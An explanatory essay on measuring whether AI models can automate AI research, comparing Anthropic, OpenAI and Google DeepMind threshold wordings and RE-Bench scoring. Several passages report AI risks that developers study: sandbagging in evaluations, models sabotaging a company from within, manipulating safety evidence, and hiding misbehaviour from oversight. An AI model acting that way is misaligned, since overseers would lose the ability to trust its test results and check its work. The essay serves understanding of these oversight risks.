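# Measuring whether an AI model can automate AI research, for threshold decisions

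## What is being measured, and why a decision depends on it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building better AI systems: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Several companies that do this work have promised to take extra precautions once their own models can do much of it or make AI progress much faster. Judging whether this has happened depends on measurements of at least four different things. Public discussion tends to confuse them, and companies' own documents occasionally do too.

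### Safety frameworks and thresholds

Developers make these promises in safety frameworks, their published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote the first framework that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds.

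A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers an obligation. For example, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft for models that can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments in the post that introduced the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026).

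The consequences of crossing a threshold have softened over time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following the recommendations alone. Crossing a threshold still has consequences, including risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Commitments that were once voluntary can also now be legally binding, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds and to comply with it.

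### Why AI research is on the list

Most thresholds describe a fairly direct route to harm, such as a weapon or a cyberattack. Writing training code doesn't itself hurt anyone, but developers list AI R&D because it amplifies the other threats. Anthropic writes that it could, by itself, accelerate AI improvement until all the other listed threats "develop very quickly". METR adds that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can put oversight and safeguards in place.

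*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much checking the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by increasing the need for checking and by reducing how much gets done. AI systems produce more code, experiments and decisions per day that someone ought to review, and if progress is faster, each decision also carries higher stakes. At the same time, a company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code needed to notice errors.

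Automation could also make oversight easier. AI agents leave logs that are easier to audit than a human colleague's work, researchers freed from routine work could spend the time on review, and AI tools may themselves become good reviewers. Chan and colleagues leave the net effect open, but they are pessimistic in one respect. Automation may speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety is harder to measure, particularly if a system hides its misbehaviour. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the speed of AI progress determines how quickly the risks increase.

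### The stages of the work

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages, all of which one small project can illustrate. Suppose a team wonders whether its next model would be cheaper to run if it used "sparse attention", a design in which a language model compares each word with only some of the others.

- **Choosing ideas.** The team decides whether sparse attention deserves a month of work when it could spend that month cleaning the training data. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.
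- **Designing experiments.** Someone writes the new attention code, finds out why it crashes, and prepares the data for a fair comparison with the old design. Coding agents have made their clearest gains here.
- **Running experiments.** The team spreads the training run over many machines, watches the logs, and intervenes when a machine fails or the numbers drift. Evidence on how well AI does this was still thin when Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026.
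- **Analysing results.** The new model is slightly worse but much cheaper. Is the loss real or an accident of one run, and will it grow in a larger model? The answer feeds the next round of ideas.

The time a stage of research takes doesn't show how much depends on it. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They said that high-level planning takes relatively few hours but is crucial to a project's success, while coding and debugging take many hours. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, and some of their accounts of a working week suggested that capable agents could take on at least half of those hours. One researcher warned that hours saved are a poor guide to the effect on research, which could be much larger or much smaller. The interviews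 predate today's coding agents, but that warning has held up.

### Four quantities

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 researchers. Each works 40 hours a week, spending 20 on coding and 20 on everything else, such as choosing ideas, watching runs and debating results. They share one cluster of chips, which is always in full use.

In a hypothetical laboratory, a new model raises the success rate on a suite of tidy, automatically graded programming problems from 40% to 90%, but almost nothing else changes in the first months. The laboratory's real tasks have vague goals, depend on what another team is doing, and may take weeks to show whether the work was any good. Nobody has yet given an AI agent permission to launch jobs on the cluster, either. Chan and colleagues complain that rising benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it still is.

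A year later the agents have their permissions and write 80% of the code, so the **share of real work AI does** has risen a great deal. This cuts each researcher's weekly coding from 20 hours to 4, but adds 12 hours of reading and repairing what the agents wrote. Work that used to take 40 hours now takes 36 (4 of coding, 12 of review, 20 of the rest), so useful output per researcher has risen by only 11%. The share could also rise with no gain in output, if the agents mostly write code that nobody would have paid a person to write. So when a company reports that AI generates half of its new code, as Google's parent Alphabet did in 2026, its productivity may have risen a lot or very little.

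**Researcher uplift** is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes coding instantaneous with no need for review, the same output takes 20 hours. Uplift is then 2, the most that faster coding alone can achieve. If coding becomes ten times faster, the same output takes 22 hours and uplift is 1.8; if it becomes a thousand times faster, uplift is just under 2. In general, when AI reduces the time for a fraction *f* of the work to zero and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*).

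That ceiling depends on the assumption that nothing can replace the other half of the work, which is sometimes false. If coding took almost no effort, a researcher could build ten versions of an idea and compare the results, instead of thinking hard about which one to build. The extra coding would replace some of her scarce judgement and raise the ceiling, but she would still need chips to run all ten versions.

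Uplift differs here from **overall speed-up**, the factor by which AI progress as a whole speeds up. The researchers now have twice as many experiments ready, but the cluster was already full, so they can't run twice as many. They may, however, pick better experiments from the longer queue.

Even without a queue, the two numbers would differ. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic gives an example of normal progress in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice that rate would mean two years' gain in one, or 81-fold. Suppose the laboratory's doubled output doubles the pace of algorithmic improvement, so that efficiency grows ninefold in the year, while its supply of chips still triples. The total gain is then 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. Reaching 81-fold with the same chips would require efficiency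 to grow 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic improvement in one. Anthropic's earlier wording did not specify whether it meant doubled progress or doubled productivity. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), readers noticed the ambiguity and the company settled on progress in April.

Overall speed-up can also rise without help from AI if the company buys more chips or hires more people. Anyone who measures an acceleration therefore needs a separate argument about what caused it.

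The gaps between these quantities are large. In October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, after more than two months with access to internal data, estimated that the company was progressing at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

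The essay *Four views of AI automation* sorts the measurements in a similar way (by model, researcher, laboratory and economy) and argues for caring most about the laboratory. A laboratory can identify its own bottlenecks, train models to relieve them, and use the gain immediately in the next round, whereas a researcher's extra output seldom makes that researcher more productive. When the essay appeared, there were no public studies at the laboratory level.

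### Labour acceleration

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a definition that falls between researcher uplift and overall speed-up. AI accelerates AI R&D labour by a factor of Y if it helps a company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees work Y times faster would. The definition assumes that the company may spend as much on running AI assistants as on salaries, and that it has had a reasonable time, such as six months, to integrate them. The comparison is with the AI systems that were public in January 2023.

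The imagined staff do everything faster, including thinking, so an AI that only speeds up typing counts for little. The staff don't get more chips, and Greenblatt also leaves out the design of better hardware. Research needs computing power as well as labour, and he is explicit that making labour five times faster need not make research five times faster. The gap between the two should grow as labour accelerates, because computing power becomes the scarcer input. He prefers to measure labour because people disagree about how much chips constrain research, and he wants a measure of what the AI can do that doesn't depend on the answer.

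Developers now train models partly on data that other models generate and grade, and it is far from clear that people could replace this work at any plausible speed. Read literally, the definition might therefore imply that some fairly modest models had already doubled research labour. Greenblatt replied that only work employees would otherwise do, or typically do, should count, and he conceded that this makes the definition less precise. The narrower definition could also miss a model that is mediocre at researchers' daily work, and so scores below 2, but mass-produces training material that greatly speeds up progress. One suggested fix is to count either doubled labour or a clear rise in overall progress.

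### Early signs and late signs

Test scores are a leading indicator because they change before the overall speed of research does, and overall speed-up is a lagging indicator. OpenAI uses these labels in its highest threshold for self-improvement, where the leading indicator is a superhuman research agent and the lagging indicator is successive models arriving roughly five times faster for a sustained period. A leading indicator gives a developer time to prepare, but it requires an uncertain inference from tests to real research. Waiting for a lagging indicator reduces that guesswork, but the developer then spends several months of fast progress under its old safeguards before it can confirm the speed-up.

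Developers have mostly relied on one kind of leading indicator, the rule-out test. The tester picks a task that any model with the dangerous capability could surely do. If the model fails, it lacks the capability, and the developer can continue as before. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with existing protections if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and failing a rule-out test is evidence of that distance.

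The inference holds only if the task is necessary for the capability and the failure is genuine. A model can fail because the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. OpenAI also studies sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use.

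When a model passes a rule-out test, the developer loses its argument that the model is safe but gains no proof that it is dangerous. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives an example from biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, but slower laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have arrived. The same problem has appeared in AI R&D. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

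### Two ways to be wrong

A developer that has to decide on such evidence can make two mistakes. The first is a false alarm, in which it declares a threshold crossed when the model is still short of it. Most of the burden falls on the developer, which does extra security work, delays releases and spends researchers' hours on review. Its customers also wait longer for the product. Anthropic argues that a false alarm may harm the public too, because if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. This argument suits a company that would rather not stop, but it may still be right.

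If a developer misses a threshold crossing, it continues to use safeguards meant for a weaker model. Much of the resulting harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. California's law indicates the scale of harm that concerns legislators. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Delay is also unusually harmful with AI R&D, because if the rate of progress has doubled, a company that notices six months late has already allowed a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

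The party that usually decides whether a threshold has been crossed therefore bears most of the burden of a false alarm but only part of the harm from a missed crossing. This is a reason to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, and it published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also concedes that its uncertainty is a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act.

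## How the thresholds are worded

Anthropic added a threshold for AI R&D to its safety framework in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have superficially similar thresholds, but a model could meet one company's threshold long before another's. Testers have to make several decisions before they can measure a model against any of these thresholds, because none is worded specifically enough.

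### Anthropic's current threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a threshold called "automated R&D in key domains". The concern is AI that takes over or greatly speeds up the work of big, first-rate research teams in any field where rapid progress could upset international security. Energy, robotics and weapons are among the examples, but for now Anthropic tests only AI R&D, which it finds easier to assess. It will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

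- **Substitution.** Its models could fully replace its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** It observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

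To count as "double the earlier rate", progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest progress it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

The acceleration test requires AI to be a cause, so a doubling that comes from hiring, extra chips or a general rise in productivity doesn't count. But the standard of proof is low. Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation contributed substantially, and a company whose staff use AI all day would struggle to call that implausible.

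The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act on a forecast. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors in November that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

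### What follows from crossing it

Anthropic lists several of its own plans next to the threshold. It will fund ambitious security research. It will also keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including its models. It will assess its models systematically for bad tendencies, partly by examining their internal workings. It also intends its own staff and tools to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

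These plans are better understood as dated goals that Anthropic pursues whether or not a model crosses the threshold, so not all of them should be counted as consequences of crossing it. Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

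Anthropic calls a model that crosses the threshold "highly capable", and two further sets of rules apply to such a model. If a risk report covers one and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, Anthropic must obtain a full external review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions and publish their own findings, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days.

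The label also triggers commitments about competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies in a close race where one competitor is careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

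Anthropic recommends the most demanding measures to the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them alone. A developer past the threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own initiative. By then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind these arguments, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

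Anthropic has since added a measure to limit the speed of self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days in the post announcing the wait.

### The entry-level test

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for self-replication with one for AI R&D. Its first policy had required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and it began to worry more about AI that could advance AI development faster than anyone could assess the results. It also hoped that automation of AI R&D would give early warning of automation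 in other sciences.

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold into two levels:

- **AI R&D-4**, the entry-level researcher threshold, applied to a model that could "fully automate" the job of a junior researcher who works for Anthropic only remotely.
- **AI R&D-5**, the two-years-in-one threshold, was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

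A model at the entry-level threshold required security strong enough to keep non-state attackers from stealing it. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing unintended goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. At AI R&D-5, security had to stop state attackers too, and Anthropic expected to need more than that.

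The affirmative case was probably the more important requirement at the entry level. In a note on its next revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explained that the dangers it associated with AI R&D-4 generally involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within rather than theft. Securing the model's files does little to prevent such sabotage.

Anthropic also named a rule-out test for both levels, consisting of a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could do these tasks autonomously, Anthropic had to begin testing for the thresholds themselves. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as past a threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

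Version 3.4 has no equivalent of either rule. The threshold is now met when Anthropic determines that it is, and the company says it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide. Under the 2025 text, an inconclusive assessment had the same effect as crossing the threshold, whereas now the threshold counts as uncrossed until Anthropic determines otherwise.

Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), two weeks after announcing its judgement on Claude Opus 4.6, which relied heavily on a staff survey. In April, it reintroduced a test about replacing staff, but this one concerned every researcher and research engineer at the company, not just entry-level staff.

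Version 3.0 kept part of the affirmative case in a new category, for AI systems that a company relies on so heavily, and gives so much access to sensitive assets, that they could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that sabotage will not happen, and says it expects to meet that standard itself. A system can fall into this category with only "moderate" capacity for autonomous work, so nobody has to decide whether it matches a junior researcher. This is arguably a better trigger for an argument about sabotage, since the risk depends as much on what a company gives its models access to as on how good they are at research. But the category doesn't measure how close AI is to automating research, and Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated R&D.

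### Two years in one, calculated

Of Anthropic's wordings, only the definition of AI R&D-5 gave a number for total growth. It relied on effective compute, which combines the computation used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. For example, if a laboratory discovers a training method that matches last year's model with a third of the computation, a new model trained with that method and the same amount of computation as last year's has three times the effective compute.

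Anthropic said the threshold would be crossed if it observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow in one year by as much as in two average years of the period from early 2018 to early 2024. It built its estimate of an average year from three factors. Training computation had grown 4.2-fold a year and algorithms had become 2.8 times as efficient, both of which it took from Epoch AI. Anthropic estimated informally that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, contributed another factor of 3. Together:

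4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

This growth compounds, so two years' worth is 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic gives as roughly 1,000. The rounding makes little difference, since 1,000-fold growth is still 1.94 years' worth. Growth of 70-fold in a year would amount to only about 1.2 years of normal progress, even though 70 is twice 35.

The result depends heavily on the informal factor, the weakest of the three inputs. If that factor were 2, growth in an average year would be 24-fold and the threshold would fall to about 550, while a factor of 4 would raise the threshold to about 2,200. Anyone applying the definition would first have had to settle on a value for this factor. They would also have had to estimate competitors' training runs, because the definition concerned the world's best model rather than Anthropic's own.

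Anthropic described AI R&D-5 as an ability to "cause" acceleration, but the growth test counted acceleration from any cause. If computation had kept growing 4.2-fold a year, algorithms and later improvements would have had to contribute a factor of about 290 instead of the usual 8.4, or 2.7 years of such progress in one year. An acceleration like that would make anyone suspect automation, but the same total could in principle come from a 146-fold increase in computation with no help from AI. An increase that large is far-fetched, though a smaller surge in spending on chips could still account for part of the growth.

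### The rewordings of 2026

Anthropic dropped the calculation in February 2026. In Version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which Anthropic called a working operationalization. The new wording referred to what a model could do rather than to observed or projected growth, and it didn't specify a unit of progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) introduced most of the present structure, including the separate tests for substitution and acceleration and the condition about the cause. It also stopped using 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic would now compare the rate of progress with the rate it would expect today without a significant contribution from AI to research.

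A historical baseline becomes less informative as spending on chips and staff changes, because a company can double its old pace simply by growing. Switching to a comparison with a world without AI assistance avoids this problem in principle, but nobody can observe such a world. The people who estimate it must guess what their colleagues would have achieved with the tools of several years ago.

The July 2026 revision dealt with an awkward case that this comparison allows. Suppose the company's effective compute grew ninefold a year in its best years before AI assistance, but a chip shortage would now limit growth to threefold a year without that assistance. If AI tools bring growth back up to ninefold, the company achieves in one year what would otherwise take two. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which satisfies the April wording's condition on speed. The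 July wording also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the company's best years before AI assistance. That would take 81-fold growth in a year, so the condition is not met.

Anthropic explains in its change log that it wouldn't want the threshold to apply if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. In that case there may be a strong argument that progress will continue at its present rate rather than accelerate, and the threshold is meant to identify the onset of dramatic self-improvement. For the same reason, the company now asks whether the trend "seems likely to" accelerate further, whereas in April it asked only whether the trend "could". It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

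The reasoning is sound if runaway progress is the only worry. But the laboratory in the example would depend on AI for half of its progress, and its staff could easily have more AI-written work than they can check. It would have the oversight gap that Chan and colleagues describe without the acceleration that Anthropic's threshold now requires. The sabotage category would cover part of that risk.

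### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This level is defined by researcher uplift, so a model can reach it without being able to replace any researcher. The amount of uplift it implies depends on how much work each researcher can delegate, so a single figure for the whole company would have to average over very different jobs.

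OpenAI's Critical level is full automation of AI R&D. A model can meet it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by bringing about a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement and four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

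Five times the normal pace of progress is a much higher threshold than twice the pace. If a "generation" corresponds to a fixed multiple of effective compute, and effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, as in Anthropic's example, then five years of progress in one would mean growth of about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for two years in one. OpenAI attaches a correspondingly severe obligation to the faster pace. It requires stronger security at High, while at Critical it undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

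Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 distinguishes acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. This wording, too, requires AI to be a cause of the speedup, but it refers to a speedup that has already happened and doesn't specify a factor. A model reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google research team whose job is to improve AI, at roughly comparable all-inclusive cost. At either level, the framework requires a review of the argument for the model's safety before external release and before large-scale internal use. The review before internal use matters because a model that speeds up research can have its full effect without being released as a product.

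### What a tester has to decide

To apply any of these wordings, a tester would need to know whose job the AI must do, what it may cost, which tools it gets, what to compare it with, and how long the result must hold. The table shows how much of this the companies have specified.

| Wording | Whose work | Cost | Tools | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | An entry-level, remote-only researcher | Not stated | Not stated | The job itself, in an unstated year | Not stated |
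| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | No particular job; growth of the world's best model | Not stated | Not stated | Average growth, 2018 to 2024 | One year, observed or projected |
| Anthropic, substitution (2026) | All research scientists and research engineers | Within a factor of 5 | Not stated | The whole staff, in an unstated year | Not stated |
| Anthropic, acceleration (2026) | No particular job; AI capabilities as a whole | Not stated | Not stated | Expected rate without AI, and fastest earlier rate without it | Three model generations for the earlier rate; not stated for the doubling |
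| OpenAI, High (2025) | A mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | Not stated | Not stated | The same researchers in 2024 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical, by results (2025) | No particular job; one generation of models | Not stated | Not stated | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | No particular job; AI progress | Not stated | Not stated | "Historical rates" | Not stated |
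| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | Any team improving AI | Roughly comparable, all-inclusive | Not stated | The team, in an unstated year | Not stated |

An entry-level researcher's job is hard to specify because it changes as AI takes over parts of it. A junior researcher might have spent 2023 cleaning data and repairing training code. If agents now do both, a junior hired today mostly directs the agents and checks their work. A model that could do everything the 2023 employee did might still fail at today's job, and the job will change again as later models automate more of it. If "entry-level" means the job as it currently exists, the threshold could keep moving indefinitely. OpenAI avoids this problem by defining its High level relative to 2024.

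The word "fully" is also a problem. A model that does 95% of a junior researcher's tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest has not fully automated the job, yet a company might stop hiring juniors because of it. In Google DeepMind's wording, "any" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model can replace at least one team, or whichever team a tester chooses, which is much harder.

Anthropic's factor of five allows very different budgets depending on which costs are included. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and uses $10 million worth of computing time for experiments. If only labour counts, an AI replacement may cost up to $5 million. If experiments count too, the human total is $11 million, so the replacement may cost up to $55 million, including its experiments. Subtracting the same $10 million for experiments leaves $45 million to run the AI, nine times as much as when only labour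 counts. The term "all-inclusive" in Google DeepMind's wording suggests that experiments count.

No company's threshold specifies which tools the model has, although the tools can determine the result. A model that only answers questions in a chat window can't replace a researcher, but the same model might if it were allowed to launch training runs and read old experiment logs, and if staff had several months to reorganise their work around it. Greenblatt's definition of labour acceleration does specify an AI budget and a period for integrating the systems. Anthropic's 2025 policy did require the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after foreseeable improvements in widely available tools and techniques.

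Anthropic's acceleration test also leaves its baseline unclear because it gives no unit for "aggregate capabilities", and different measures can show different rates of progress. If models' scores on one index rise by 10 points a year and then by 20, the rate of progress on that index has doubled, but the same models might show only half as much acceleration, or none, in effective compute or in the length of tasks they can complete. The policy uses effective compute to illustrate doubling but doesn't make it the official measure.

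Duration matters most when a company wants to distinguish a lasting change from a lucky release. Anthropic draws its baseline from at least three earlier generations of models, so one exceptional model cannot set it too high. It sets no such minimum for the doubling, so a single strong release could look like an acceleration if the company extrapolated from it. Where the threshold is replacing a person, the relevant period is longer than most tests last. A new researcher learns the code, takes on a project and needs less supervision after some months, but none of the wordings makes clear whether the AI has to do the same.

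## Research-engineering test suites

Developers can't test a model on the whole job of a research team before a product launch, so they use research-engineering suites, which are collections of smaller tasks from that job. In each task, an AI agent gets code, a computer with suitable chips and a goal, such as making a training script run faster, and a program scores the result. Developers have mostly used these suites as rule-out tests, reasoning that a model that fails at a few hours of research work can't do the months of work that the thresholds describe. This reasoning was convincing while scores were low, but models now do better than skilled people on some of the tasks.

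### RE-Bench

METR released the best-known suite, RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), in November 2024. Each of its seven tasks takes a person several hours. In two of them, the agent has to shorten the running time of a training script or write a faster version of a basic operation for a graphics chip. In two others, it has to get a language model working after someone has scrambled the part that represents words, or without some of the usual mathematical operations. In another, it uses small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. In the last two, it has to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions, or write software that gets another language model to solve programming puzzles in Rust.

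In the training-script task, Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent starts with a working script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) and has to make it run faster without changing what it produces. An engineer might time each step, find one where the chips sit idle while data loads, fix it, and run the script again. The original script takes 300 seconds and the human reference solution takes 94, according to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a short public description of the model and its test results.

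RE-Bench puts the results of all seven tasks on a common scale, on which the starting code scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. An agent that beats the reference scores above 1. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the reference solution cut it to 94. Google DeepMind describes this result as double the human baseline score. Gemini's version is twice as fast as the reference, but its score depends on how the scale measures improvement. If the scale measures seconds saved, Gemini scores 1.23, because it saved 253 seconds and the reference saved 206. If the scale uses logarithms to measure proportional reductions, Gemini scores about 1.6.

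METR also had human experts attempt the tasks. The best AI agents outscored the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had more time. An agent can write and run a first attempt within minutes, while a person may spend much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code, which helps only later. The agents used models from 2024, so the experts' lead over longer periods is weak evidence about today's models.

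Google DeepMind tests agents in a way that suits this pattern. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it gives an agent 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts, and for most tasks counts only the best attempt. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of finding an excellent solution, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 will find one.

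Running an agent several times and keeping the best attempt is fair if someone can tell which attempt worked, and a script's running time is easy to check. In the prediction task, however, the agent can't choose its best attempt because it can't see its score, so Google DeepMind uses the average of all attempts. A lot of real research resembles the prediction task. A team with 16 ideas for training a large model can't afford to try them all at full scale, and the idea that does best in small trials may not be the best one.

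### From score to verdict at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and it sets a lower alert threshold for each. If a model scores below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. If the evidence doesn't show whether a model has reached a critical level, the company applies safeguards in case it has.

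Google DeepMind ran five of the seven RE-Bench tasks when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, leaving out the GPT-2 and Rust tasks because they need internet access. It used METR's agent software with minimal changes and ran each task 24 times. To estimate the best score from 16 attempts, it repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs from the 24 and noted the best score in each sample. If it sampled with replacement, as is usual with this method, the best run appeared in about half of the samples, so one lucky run could noticeably raise the estimate.

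Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the training-script and prediction tasks and about the same on the other three. Its combined score was "substantially below the alert threshold", so Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the automation level, at which a model could do all the work of a research team. Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the acceleration level either, arguing that a model this far below the alert threshold for automation can't yet speed up AI progress substantially.

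Google DeepMind's verdict on acceleration is the weaker of the two. As worded, the acceleration level depends on whether AI progress has sped up, which the company could investigate by measuring its own progress. It instead used RE-Bench as a leading indicator, arguing that the suite covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up progress much. But a model that can't finish a single research task alone may still make a team faster by speeding up its coding.

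Three months later, Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. These scores are hard to call low, because even Gemini 3 Pro, which was substantially below the alert threshold in November, was roughly level with the human reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also below the alert threshold, so the threshold must be higher than 1.27, but Google DeepMind doesn't state it in either document.

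A threshold above 1 is reasonable because the agent gets 16 attempts at most tasks, the tasks are narrow, and the critical level concerns everything a team does. But unless Google DeepMind publishes the threshold, outsiders can't tell how close a model came to it or whether the company has moved it. The average can also hide large weaknesses. A model that scored 2, 2, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.25 on five tasks would average 1.27 but still leave a person plenty of work on the last two.

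Whether the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is wide enough also depends on how fast models improve. The average rose by 0.23 in three months, although part of the rise may come from the February tests' focus on Deep Think, a mode in which the model uses more computation for reasoning. If AI starts to speed up AI research, which the alert threshold is meant to detect, models will improve more between rounds of tests and the threshold will give less warning. A gap that used to be wide enough may then be too small.

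Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) includes no RE-Bench score. Google DeepMind judges that the model can complete individual coding tasks but isn't independent enough to chain them into a whole research workflow without human help, and that it remains below the alert threshold. This judgment is closer to what the thresholds are about than a score on isolated tasks, because a research team doesn't work that way. But a description is harder than a score to check or to compare with the next model's.

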